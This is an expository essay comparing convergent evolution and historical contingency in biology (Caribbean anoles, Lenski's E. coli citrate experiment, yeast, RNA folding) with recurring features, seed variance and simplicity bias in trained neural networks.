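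The deeper difficulty is that all animals share some developmental genes. If any shared gene makes a case parallel, almost nothing in animals is strictly convergent. Powell tried to avoid this in a 2007 article and in his dissertation, *Reading the Book of Life* (2008), by counting only the machinery directly responsible for the similar trait. He used a test from the philosophy of causation called screening off. A cause A screens off a more remote cause B from an effect E if

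P(E | A and B) = P(E | A), but P(E | A and B) ≠ P(E | B).

A screens off B from E if B does not help us predict E once we know A, while A still helps once we know B. By this test, sharing Pax-6 does not make two eyes a case of parallelism, because the later processes that shape the lens and retina screen off the gene.

Pearce (2012), in *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution*, argued that two recent attempts to draw a sharp line between convergence and parallelism had failed, and Powell accepted his criticism of the earlier work. Both kept the distinction. Pearce defends a clarified version of Gould's account, which considers the trait separately from the mechanism behind it and allows for grey areas. Powell now asks how specifically the shared machinery controls the trait. A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what we hear, but only the dial selects the station. Shared machinery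 counts strongly towards parallelism if it acts like the dial, and much less if it acts like the switch.

Gould drew a similar contrast when he compared some shared genes to bricks, which can go into any building, and others to Corinthian columns, which largely determine what the building will look like. His argument holds even if the difference is one of degree. If two lineages share half of the relevant machinery, their similarity is still evidence that the form would recur elsewhere, but weaker evidence than if they shared none.

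### The Caribbean lizards

*Anolis* lizards have evolved into much the same set of types on each of the four largest Caribbean islands: Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Species that live on lower tree trunks and the ground have long legs and run fast on broad surfaces, while those that live on twigs have short legs and creep along narrow ones. Biologists recognise six such types, called ecomorphs, though not every island has all six. In 1998, Losos and colleagues used DNA to reconstruct the lizards' family tree and found that the ecomorphs had originated independently on each island. A twig lizard on Jamaica, for example, is more closely related to the long-legged lizards there than to the twig lizards of Cuba.

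Losos and colleagues concluded that similar environments can overcome the accidents of history. The philosopher John Beatty agreed that the lizards were evidence against Gould's view. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty (2006) found two versions of contingency in Gould's writing. In one, identical starting points can lead to different outcomes. In the other, the outcome depends on what happened earlier, so a small change at the start leads to a different outcome. Together they rule out the same outcome evolving repeatedly, whether from the same ancestral starting point or from different ones, but this seems to have happened in the lizards.

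Powell and Mariscal argue that the lizards are not a valid test of Gould's thesis. The islands are separate, but the lizards that colonised them developed in nearly the same way, so inherited biases could have produced the repetition. Some direct evidence for this came in 2012, when Thomas Sanger and colleagues reported that long-legged and short-legged species already differ early in the growth of the embryo's limbs, and that separate lineages had modified the same early stage.

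Shared development cannot explain why short legs keep appearing on twigs and long legs on trunks, because the same inherited development produces every ecomorph. Selection can explain this pattern, and Blount and colleagues mention a field experiment in which lizards forced to use narrow perches evolved shorter limbs. The islands are therefore good evidence that habitat determines which of the available forms an anole will evolve, but poor evidence about animals that develop differently, such as stick insects, which also live on twigs but look nothing like twig anoles.

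Nicholas recounts that Losos had just submitted his doctoral thesis on these lizards when he read *Wonderful Life*, and was shocked by Gould's argument that evolution should not repeat itself. Yet in *Improbable Destinies* (2017), after decades of documenting convergence, Losos sided with Gould about humans. This view is compatible with his evidence of convergence, because closely related lizards on similar islands are much more likely to evolve the same features than animal evolution as a whole is to repeat itself.

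Comparisons between more distantly related species often support Gould's view. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of wood. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and reaches in with a long tongue, while an aye-aye gnaws with its teeth and reaches in with a long, thin finger. Blount and colleagues attribute the difference to ancestry, because birds have no fingers and primates have no beaks. They conclude that close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones do, though there are exceptions.

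### Replaying evolution in the laboratory

Microbiologists can run a small version of Gould's experiment, which he thought nobody could run. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, his team transfers a hundredth of each culture to fresh liquid, where the bacteria double six or seven times before they use up the glucose. Every 500 generations, the team freezes a sample, which it can later revive. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (Conway Morris, 2010) describes such experiments as the best approximation we have to rerunning the tape.

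For a long time, the evidence from the populations mostly favoured repetition. Over more than 65,000 generations, all twelve evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness, meaning that they outgrew the ancestor in the same conditions. Many of the same genes mutated in several populations, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. Differences between populations could also largely disappear. After 2,000 generations, Michael Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from each population and grew them on maltose, another sugar. Their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first, but was nearly the same after 1,000 generations.

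The major exception involved citrate, which is plentiful in the liquid but which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on it and grew several-fold. None of the other eleven has gained this ability. The change may have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it may have required earlier mutations that only this population had.

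Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If a single rare mutation were enough, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate users. But citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, and none appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor. Some earlier mutation must have made the change more likely. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, identified the step that followed as a duplication of a stretch of DNA, which switched on a citrate transporter that had been inactive in the presence of oxygen.

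Competition within the population also mattered. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial in the ancestor. But at that stage, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were sweeping through the population, and a weak citrate user could not have kept up. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful until further mutations made it slightly beneficial again. By that time competition had eased, and the citrate users lasted long enough to improve.

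This history supports Gould's claim that small early differences can decide whether a major change happens. It gives less support to his wider thesis that selection within populations cannot explain the large-scale pattern of evolution. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, point out that natural selection can itself make outcomes contingent, for example when the result depends on the order in which mutations arise. Gould's wider thesis needs contingency from other sources, such as mass extinctions, but the citrate users arose largely through mutation and selection in a flask.

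Citrate use also looks more or less contingent depending on the conditions. In 2016, Scott Minnich, Carolyn Hovde and a colleague reported that selecting directly for growth on citrate had produced dozens of citrate-using mutants of *E. coli*, some within about a hundred generations. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no further citrate users have arisen in Lenski's experiment, which gives the impression that the path to the trait is contingent. The two results are compatible if the daily supply of fresh glucose in Lenski's flasks keeps weak citrate users from getting established.

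Lenski's twelve populations all descend from one strain, so their similarities fit Gould's account as well as Conway Morris's. Testing the two accounts against each other requires putting organisms with different inherited machinery into the same conditions. N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, came close to this by evolving ten populations of fission yeast for 10,000 generations in the conditions that an earlier experiment had used for budding yeast. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but their lineages separated so long ago that the order of the genes no longer matches.

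Within each species, separate populations evolved mutations in some of the same genes. N’Guessan and colleagues found 19 genes in which mutations had taken over in at least two of the ten fission yeast populations, most of them involved in coping with low oxygen. The most common adaptation changed how the cells process sugar, making them less dependent on oxygen. Wild fission yeasts have evolved similar changes, but the budding yeast populations did not. Their repeated mutations were concentrated in other genes, including ones for mating and for making adenine, a building block of DNA.

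Gould would have predicted this pattern of repeated solutions within a lineage and different solutions across lineages. The test is imperfect, because identical conditions may pose different problems to different organisms. Fission yeast cannot grow without its oxygen-using machinery, while budding yeast can, so a shortage of oxygen probably matters more to fission yeast. Li and colleagues' four neural networks shared a single architecture, so they are comparable to the populations of one yeast species, and the experiment had no equivalent of the second species.

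## How far gradient descent resembles natural selection

In October 2021, Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, posted a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, that compares convergent evolution to universality. In both, an optimization process (evolution or gradient descent) produces the same result several times independently. Olah called the note speculative and wrote it as a layperson in biology, but Simon and colleagues made much the same comparison five years later.

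Olah also pointed out that the famous cases of convergence are mostly abilities, such as echolocation in bats and dolphins, while universality concerns the internal parts that produce an ability. The equivalent of shared echolocation would be two image classifiers that can both recognise dogs, which is unsurprising because engineers trained both to do it. Olah compared a recurring feature to a chemical that two organisms have both evolved to use, and a recurring circuit to the same mutation arising twice.

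Convergent evolution sometimes produces similar internal parts. In 2010, two research teams reported that echolocating bats and dolphins had evolved some of the same changes in prestin, a protein in the inner ear. But selection favours good hearing whichever proteins produce it. Training similarly lowers the loss whichever features are responsible, so a shared ability is weak evidence of shared parts. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that in networks, as in evolution, different systems often perform the same function in different ways.

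### Matching the terms

| Evolution | Training a network |
|---|---|
| Environment | Training data and loss |
| Body plan and inherited development | Architecture |
| Genes | Weights |
| Sources of variation | Random initialization, the order of the training examples, and the optimizer (the exact rule for changing the weights) |
| Common ancestor | Shared starting weights or a shared base model |

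The data and the loss determine which networks do well, much as water determines which bodies swim well. The architecture limits what training can produce. For example, a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it can't use one set for the top half and another for the bottom, even if that would work better.

The analogy is weaker for variation. Mutations supply new variants for as long as a lineage lasts. In training, the randomness comes mainly from the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the optimizer updates a single network.

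Two networks that start from different random weights have no common ancestor in the relevant sense, because random weights contain few useful features to inherit. But developers of language models often train one large base model and then train it further for different purposes, which is called fine-tuning. The base model is the common ancestor of all the fine-tuned versions.

### Sorting the cases

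If two fine-tuned versions of one base model share a feature, they most likely inherited it from the base, which makes it a homology. Finding the feature in both is therefore hardly better evidence about the world than finding it in one. The review *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically changes the weights only slightly and leaves a model in the same low-loss region as its base. Networks trained from different random starts end up in separate regions.

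In *The Butterfly Effect*, however, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that a longer first stage of training sometimes made fine-tuned language models more likely to end up in different regions. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model could also learn the same new feature independently, which would be parallelism. Biologists rarely have the ancestor to examine, but researchers who have the base model can check whether it already contained the feature.

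Separately trained networks with the same architecture, like the four that Li and colleagues compared, are a case of parallelism. They inherited no features from each other, but their shared design shaped what each could learn. Networks that differ in both architecture and training data come closest to strict convergence. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in four image classifiers are an intermediate case, because the classifiers' architectures differ but are all convolutional. Even very different networks usually share gradient descent, a layered design and some of their data, so their convergence is strict only to a degree, as it is in animals.

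Features may also pass between networks that never shared weights. Developers often train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Meta made the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters partly in this way, which may help explain why steering directions carry over from them to the 8-billion version. Distillation is a little like bacteria picking up genes from other species. Agreement between such models is weak evidence of convergence, even if their architectures differ.

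### Random mutation and the gradient

Under some conditions, natural selection follows a gradient without computing it. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved this for a very simple evolutionary process in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They start with a single network and add a small random number to every weight at once. If the loss falls, they keep the change. If it rises by ΔL, they keep the change with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the selection is, and otherwise restore the old weights. Then they repeat the process.

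When the mutations are small, the weights θ, averaged over many runs from the same starting point, change over time as

dθ/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇L(θ),

where σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. A single run follows the same path with random noise added.

The reason is easiest to see in the strictest version, which rejects every mutation that raises the loss. Only the part of a small mutation that points up or down the slope affects the loss. The sideways part is equally likely to point either way, so it cancels out over many mutations. The part along the slope doesn't cancel, because uphill mutations are rejected. On average, each mutation moves the network downhill by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is.

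Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. They averaged 1,000 runs of a network with 90 weights and 100 runs of a deeper one with 7,489. The averaged weights closely matched those from gradient descent, except when the mutations were too large. In the deeper network, though, the random movement in a typical mutation step is about 150 times as large as the average downhill movement, so it takes a great many mutations to make the same progress as a few steps of gradient descent.

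The proof covers one network at a time, so the closest natural case is a population in which each mutation either spreads to every member or disappears before the next one arises. Whitelam and colleagues explicitly exclude populations that interact and mutations that change the architecture.

The averaging matters even more for convergence, because if separate runs reach different solutions, the average of their weights may not match any of them. The proof therefore supports the claim that selection and gradient descent push a network in the same direction from the same point, but it does not show that they would eventually produce the same features.

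### Where the analogy breaks down

Gradient descent has no population, and nothing in it reproduces or dies. In Lenski's flasks, weak citrate users probably disappeared because rivals outgrew them, but a slightly useful feature in a neural network can't be lost that way. Neurons within a network may compete, though. Olah suggests, with low confidence, that many neurons begin to detect similar things early in training, and that once one does the job best, the others shift to different tasks.

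A second difference is that mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, while gradient descent calculates a useful direction in which to change each weight. Training therefore does not depend on rare mutations, which probably makes it more repeatable than evolution. But gradient descent, like evolution, takes no account of later benefits, because each step is based only on the effect of very small changes.

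Suppose two weights, a and b, lower the loss by their product ab. If both are zero, changing either one alone doesn't change the loss, so the slope is zero and neither weight moves. Random starting weights avoid this, because the slope for a is proportional to b. Features whose weights happen to start larger also grow faster, so the random starting weights can influence which of two equally useful features a network learns.

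A network's loss function and data also normally stay the same throughout a stage of training, whereas an animal's environment changes, partly because other organisms evolve. Game-playing networks that train against copies of themselves are an exception. When the training target is fixed, we should expect solutions to recur more often in networks than in nature, even if the number of good solutions were the same.

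Engineers choose a network's architecture before training starts, whereas animal body plans evolved. Olah compares the repeated filters of convolution to the repeated segments of an animal's body, but people designed convolution. The way an animal lineage develops can also change over time, while a network normally keeps the same architecture throughout training. In this respect, Gould's explanation is more plausible for networks than for animals, because the shared constraint normally stays fixed.

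The last difference affects how researchers can test that explanation. In animals, development produces a form before selection acts on it, so Alberch and Gale could study how limbs lose toes in embryos that selection had not yet affected. In a network, training creates features and favours the useful ones in the same process, and the architecture influences every step, so researchers can't observe the available variants before selection begins. They can still separate the causes by training different architectures on the same pictures, or by examining what networks compute before training.

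### Whether architectures evolve

Engineers keep the architectures that perform well and copy parts of them into new designs, so architectures do go through a kind of variation and selection. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 architectural traits that research groups invented three to five times each. They include attention, which controls how much each part of the input draws on the other parts; normalization, which keeps activations within a steady range; and gating, in which one signal controls how much of another passes through. Each of these three still has four origins under a stricter count that requires different fields of application and no shared authors.

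Spiro concedes that machine learning researchers read each other's work, whereas species do not communicate, and so treats the counts as upper bounds. The objection is serious because an engineer who reads about attention in translation software and adapts it to pictures has borrowed an idea, even if the two papers have no author in common. To establish that an invention was independent, a historian would have to show that the later group did not know of the earlier work.

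Even truly independent groups have similar mathematical training and use chips that are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, so their inventions would often be closer to parallelism than to strict convergence.

Spiro also collected 568 published experiments in which researchers removed a component from a network. Performance fell in 68% of them, barely changed in 19% and improved in 13%. In the organisms used for comparison, 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial. Spiro attributes the higher rate in networks to engineers testing changes that they expect to help. However, the 13% is not very reliable, because in the wider collection of 935 experiments, 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers showed an improvement, while none of the 140 that Spiro gathered by hand did. Removing a part that engineers added on purpose is also only loosely comparable to a random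 mutation.

Selection among architectures makes it harder to separate features that recur because of the problem from features that recur because of the design. Convolution suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. If convolution makes networks more likely to learn edge detectors, the shared design explains why the detectors recur, but that design reflects a fact about photographs.

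### Replaying a training run

Researchers can restart training from a saved copy of a network, much as Blount and colleagues revived frozen bacteria. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for k steps, copied them, and trained both copies to the end. The copies received the pictures in different random orders and with different alterations, also random. By varying k, Frankle and colleagues could find when the outcome stopped depending on this randomness.

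To compare two finished copies with weights W₁ and W₂, they tested networks along the straight line between them. The height of the barrier between the copies is

max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂)),

where E is the error and α runs from 0 to 1. If the error rose by less than two percentage points along the line, they counted the copies as having reached the same region.

When Frankle and colleagues made the copies at the very start of training, only LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, passed this test. For the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Their copies did reach the same region when made later, after 1.5% of training for VGG-16, 3% for ResNet-20, 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. This does not seem to be because later copies have less training left in which to drift apart, since the results were almost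 identical when the later copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 got a full-length training run of their own.

Kwok and colleagues removed the remaining randomness by giving both copies the same pictures in the same order and slightly disturbing the weights of only one copy. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send a ResNet-20 to a different region. After 0.5% of training, equally small disturbances had much less effect. Wider, shallower networks and a gentler start to training reduced the sensitivity but did not remove it. This resembles one kind of contingency that Beatty found in Gould's writing, in which a small early difference leads to a different outcome.

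*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) adds a reason why copies might stay apart even without a barrier. It repeats the branching experiment with a ResNet-110. The barrier in the loss shrank as the split came later, but the loss was still more sharply curved in the middle of the low-loss line between the copies than at its ends. Noise in training tends to push networks away from sharply curved places, so each copy may remain near its own end of the line.

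The straight-line test can make networks seem more different than they are, because two equivalent networks may fail it if their neurons are in a different order. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that reordering the neurons can nearly remove the barrier between some separately trained networks. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the neurons in their diverged copies, but the barriers did not shrink. The copies' internal representations also differed more when the barrier was higher. The researchers conclude that the copies probably compute different functions, although they can't rule out that a better reordering exists.

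Different regions may also be connected. Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths of low error to connect all their networks, because earlier studies had found such paths between networks trained from different starting points.

None of these tests shows which features would recur. Li and colleagues' four networks started from different random weights and very probably ended in different regions, yet they shared many edge detectors. So the region a network reaches can depend on chance even if many of its features don't.

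### Many runs of one language model

Language models are expensive to train, so for years researchers mostly studied a single run of each. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled fifty runs of the Pythia language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run had a different seed, a number that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of its training text.

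Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy and went through similar phases of training at similar times, except for two of the largest models, whose loss suddenly spiked. The runs agreed less on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. At that level, on questions with four equally popular answers, two runs would choose the same answer about five times in eight.

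Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how closely training runs agreed over time by comparing the next-token probabilities from five runs of each model size. Early on, the runs quickly became more alike because all of them were learning how common each token is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the surrounding text and became much less alike, even though the predictions of every size kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest did not.

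The agreement also depended on the token. By the end of training, the runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but poorly on rare words and on nouns and verbs. On rare words they agreed even less than before training, when every run gave nearly equal probability to every token. This may be because the shared training text has enough examples of common words to bring the runs into agreement, but leaves more to chance for rare ones.

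Parts of the models recur too. Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between tokens, and Trott looked for heads that attend to the token immediately before. These heads appeared at about the same time in training runs of models of four sizes, after roughly a thousand steps. Their position varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in the third layer in some runs and in the fourth in others. A researcher could expect to find such a head in a new run, but would have to search the layers for it.

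Some abilities never appear in certain training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and one that did badly, with few in between. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

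Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they randomized its last attention layer and its output layer and retrained it 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the retraining data, some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version learned to answer in the right format, while others almost never used it. When the questions made up more than a fifth of the data, all 80 runs learned the format. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned it consistently when they made up a tenth.

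In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the Pythia runs. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, at different times. The ability appeared abruptly, together with attention heads that attend to the previous token and heads that copy an earlier one. When they inserted the later attention patterns into a copy of the model saved just before the ability appeared, that copy gained most of the ability.

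Larger models therefore seem nearly certain to reach some outcomes that smaller models reach only by luck. This is evidence against a strong form of contingency in networks, at least for useful abilities that every run has the means to learn. It does not settle the disagreement between Conway Morris and Gould, because all the Pythia runs share an architecture and were trained on the same text. The Pythia models are also far smaller than current commercial ones, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

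Models that behave alike can also differ in ways that matter later. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) mentions evidence that language models can retain a recognisable trace of their training seed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared language models that matched in general capability, instruction following and refusal of requests, but whose initial training had ended with different data. After identical further training, they no longer behaved alike.

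## Forms that recur because they are easy to reach

Conway Morris explained repeated forms mainly by selection, and Gould mainly by inherited development. A form can also recur simply because far more genetic sequences, or far more settings of a neural network's weights, produce it than produce the alternatives. Two dice likewise total seven more often than any other number because more combinations add up to it.

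RNA is good for studying this because a computer can predict fairly accurately which form a sequence will take. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter. It folds because letters in different parts of the chain bond with each other, and the pattern of bonds is called its secondary structure. Biologists call the sequence the genotype and the form it produces the phenotype. The genotype–phenotype map is the rule that determines which form each sequence produces.

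The map from RNA sequence to structure is very uneven. The approximately 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 letters fold into only 11,219 structures, and 5% of the structures account for 58% of the sequences.

### Frequency and waiting time

The frequency of a form p is

F = N_p / N_G,

where N_p is the number of genotypes that produce p and N_G is the number of all genotypes. If every mutation led to a random genotype, each would have a probability F of producing p, and it would take 1/F mutations on average to produce it for the first time. A form with a frequency of one in a hundred would take about a hundred mutations, and a form with a frequency of one in a million about a million.

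Real mutations usually change one letter at a time, so what matters is how many of the single-letter changes available to the population lead to p. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, call this proportion φ. A population of N sequences, each L letters long, with a probability μ of a mutation at each letter, produces about NLμ mutations per generation. When the population is varied enough to explore many sequences at once, the median time until p first appears is

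T = ln 2 / (NLμφ).

If all members of the population share one sequence, a different factor replaces N, but the time is still proportional to 1/φ.

Schaper and Louis checked this with simulated populations of fixed size. In each generation, fitter sequences were more likely to become parents, and copying introduced random mutations. When the researchers assigned forms to sequences at random, φ was almost equal to F. For real RNA folding, φ was only roughly proportional to F, and some common structures could not be reached directly from the population's starting structure.

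Even so, the waiting times differed enormously. In a simulation with 20-letter sequences, the population found the most common structures in about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, it had still missed over 42% of the structures that were one mutation away from some sequence with the starting structure. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than ten trillion generations.

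### A common form against a fitter one

Suppose a population produces one new mutation per generation, and two forms would improve on its present one. The common form arises in one mutation out of 100 and raises fitness by 1%. The rare form arises in one out of 10,000 and raises fitness by 5%. Most new mutants die out by chance even if they are fitter, and the probability that a mutant with a small advantage s eventually takes over is about 2s. This gives the following rates:

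| | Common form | Rare form |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per mutation | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |
| Fitness advantage | 1% | 5% |
| Probability that a new mutant takes over | about 2% | about 10% |
| Average wait for a successful mutant | 5,000 generations | 100,000 generations |

The common form therefore wins about 20 times out of 21, although it is much less fit. The rare form would need a hundred times the common form's advantage to win half the time. If the map allows the common form to mutate into the rare one, the population may still improve later. If every route between them passes through less fit forms, the population may keep the common form for a very long time.

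Schaper and Louis found the same effect in simulations with RNA sequences of 12 letters. From the starting structure, 6.7% of mutations led to one fitter structure and 0.15% to another, and neither of these could mutate directly into the other. The common structure was much more likely to take over a population of 1,000, even when the rare one was much fitter. When mutations were infrequent, the common structure did even better than a calculation like the one above predicts. In that case the population kept the same sequence for a long time and mutations produced each neighbouring sequence repeatedly, so a common structure among those neighbours appeared many times in quick succession.

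Higher mutation rates made the population more likely to find the rare structure. But mutations also destroyed it more often than they destroyed common structures, because fewer of its neighbouring sequences folded the same way.

Populations can still reach the best forms when maps are uneven. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Greenbury and colleagues took three realistic genotype–phenotype maps, gave the forms random fitness values, and chose a random form as the fittest. The shared properties of such maps made it more likely that there was a path to the fittest form with no step that lowered fitness. One reason is that many mutations leave the form unchanged, so a population can drift through different sequences until a better form comes within reach.

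The two results are compatible, because a path can exist without a population following it. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the number of available paths to a peak poorly predicts how often evolving populations reach it. With enough time a population might reach the rare form, but the environment may change first.

### The hammerhead ribozyme

Many RNA molecules do work in the cell themselves instead of carrying instructions for a protein. In *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution of non-coding RNA*, Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015) asked whether these molecules reflect the unevenness of the map. They took natural sequences of 20 to 126 letters from a database and compared their structures with two artificial samples. One consisted of the structures of random sequences, in which common structures dominate. The other was an estimate of the result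 of picking at random from all possible structures, each equally likely.

The natural molecules closely resembled the random sequences. Molecules 55 letters long have about four trillion possible structures, but about 0.1% of these account for roughly three quarters of both the random sequences and the natural molecules. A structure picked at random from all the possible ones would have about ten stems, which are stretches where two parts of the chain pair up. Natural molecules and random sequences of this length usually have only three or four.

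The hammerhead ribozyme is a natural RNA molecule with three stems that cuts its own chain. It occurs in all three domains of life, and it also emerged repeatedly when researchers started with random RNA in the laboratory and selected for self-cutting. Dingle and colleagues suggest that it recurs mainly because it is easy to find. They estimate that about 7 × 10²³ sequences of 55 letters fold into a typical hammerhead structure. According to the curve they fitted, that is over a hundred million times as many as for a typical structure of that length. They also suggest that better or equally good self-cutting molecules may exist among the structures that evolution is unlikely ever to try, so the hammerhead's recurrence is not good evidence that it is the best solution.

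Dingle and colleagues did not test this explanation. To test it, researchers would have to design self-cutting molecules with rare structures and compare how well they and the hammerhead cut. If the hammerhead cut much better than all of them, selection would explain more of its recurrence than Dingle and colleagues suppose.

To explain the match between natural and random RNA, Dingle and colleagues propose that many structures are good enough, and that selection mainly acts on the details of the sequence within whichever structure arises. The match could also occur if secondary structure hardly mattered to these molecules. They think this unlikely, because secondary structure helps to determine the molecule's three-dimensional shape, and the match remained strong when they kept only molecules whose structure is known to matter. Natural molecules do have slightly more bonds than random ones,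 which suggests some selection for stability.

If they are right about the hammerhead, it fits neither of the usual categories. Strict convergence is supposed to show the power of selection, and parallelism the influence of machinery inherited from a common ancestor. The bias in RNA folding comes from the chemistry of the molecule rather than the history of one lineage. Dingle and colleagues expect a replay of evolution to produce much the same set of shapes "as long as RNA graces the replay".

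That condition means Gould could still be partly right, since life might have used a different molecule. But the bias differs from the developmental constraints he had in mind, which were products of earlier evolution and might have turned out differently. The bias is also a problem for Conway Morris, because two lineages with no relevant shared ancestry could evolve the same RNA structure, and the match would not show that the structure was the best one available.

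It is less certain how far this extends beyond RNA. Computer models of proteins, gene networks and development have similarly uneven maps, and Srivastava and colleagues mention a 2025 model of leaf growth in which a bias towards simple leaf shapes could explain evolutionary trends without selection. But the idea is hard to test for whole animals, because nobody can count the genotypes that would produce, for example, a dolphin's outline.

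### Random weights and simple functions

Ard Louis, a co-author of both RNA papers, applied the same reasoning to neural networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) treats the weights as the genotype and the function the network computes as the phenotype. The parameter–function map takes each setting of the weights to the function it produces.

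To count how often each function occurs, Valle Pérez and colleagues needed a network small enough for functions to repeat. They chose one with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. A function gives an answer for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights, without any training, and recorded which function each one produced.

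Some functions came up many times in the ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. A function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common function was about a tenth as likely as the most common one. The fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. Extended to all the functions, the curve implies that the most and least common differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can only cover about ten orders of magnitude.

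The common functions were simple ones. Here "simple" means that a short description is enough to reproduce the function. The list "no, no, no" and so on, 128 times, has a very short description, while a list of 128 coin tosses usually has none shorter than the list itself. No program can calculate the length of the shortest possible description in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used approximations such as how well the list compresses. An earlier result from information theory then sets a ceiling on the probability of a function f:

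P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate length of its description in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the map and not on the function. If a is 1, every ten extra bits lower the ceiling about a thousandfold. A complicated function therefore cannot be common, although a simple one can still be rare.

The bound applies to maps that are simple to describe and that send many inputs to the same output. It proves that any bias in such a map must favour simple outputs, but not that the map is biased. RNA folding also follows the bound. Many weight settings might produce the same simple function. For instance, if the last neuron has a large enough negative constant added to its input, the network outputs "no" for every input, even when the earlier weights vary a great deal.

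Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar relation in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs, although they had to approximate the probabilities. For the small network, they also compared how often two training methods arrived at each function with an estimate of how often random sampling would find it among the functions that fit the training data. The two frequencies agreed fairly closely, with some scatter. The researchers call this promising but say the question needs much more work.

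These experiments concern the function a network computes, not the features it uses to do so. A bias towards simple functions narrows down what the networks compute, which makes shared features more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

### Architecture or optimizer

A random setting of the weights involves no training, so any bias must come from the architecture and the range of weights that the researchers sample. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that this bias would explain why trained networks tend to learn simple functions if training behaves much like random guessing. But the optimizer might add another bias.

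In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed that a network's architecture mostly explains why it does well on new data after training. According to their volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that do badly. Almost any method that finds a fit should therefore find one that does well on new data. They tested this with a procedure called guess and check, which draws random weights until a network labels all the training examples correctly. The results were similar to those of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time.

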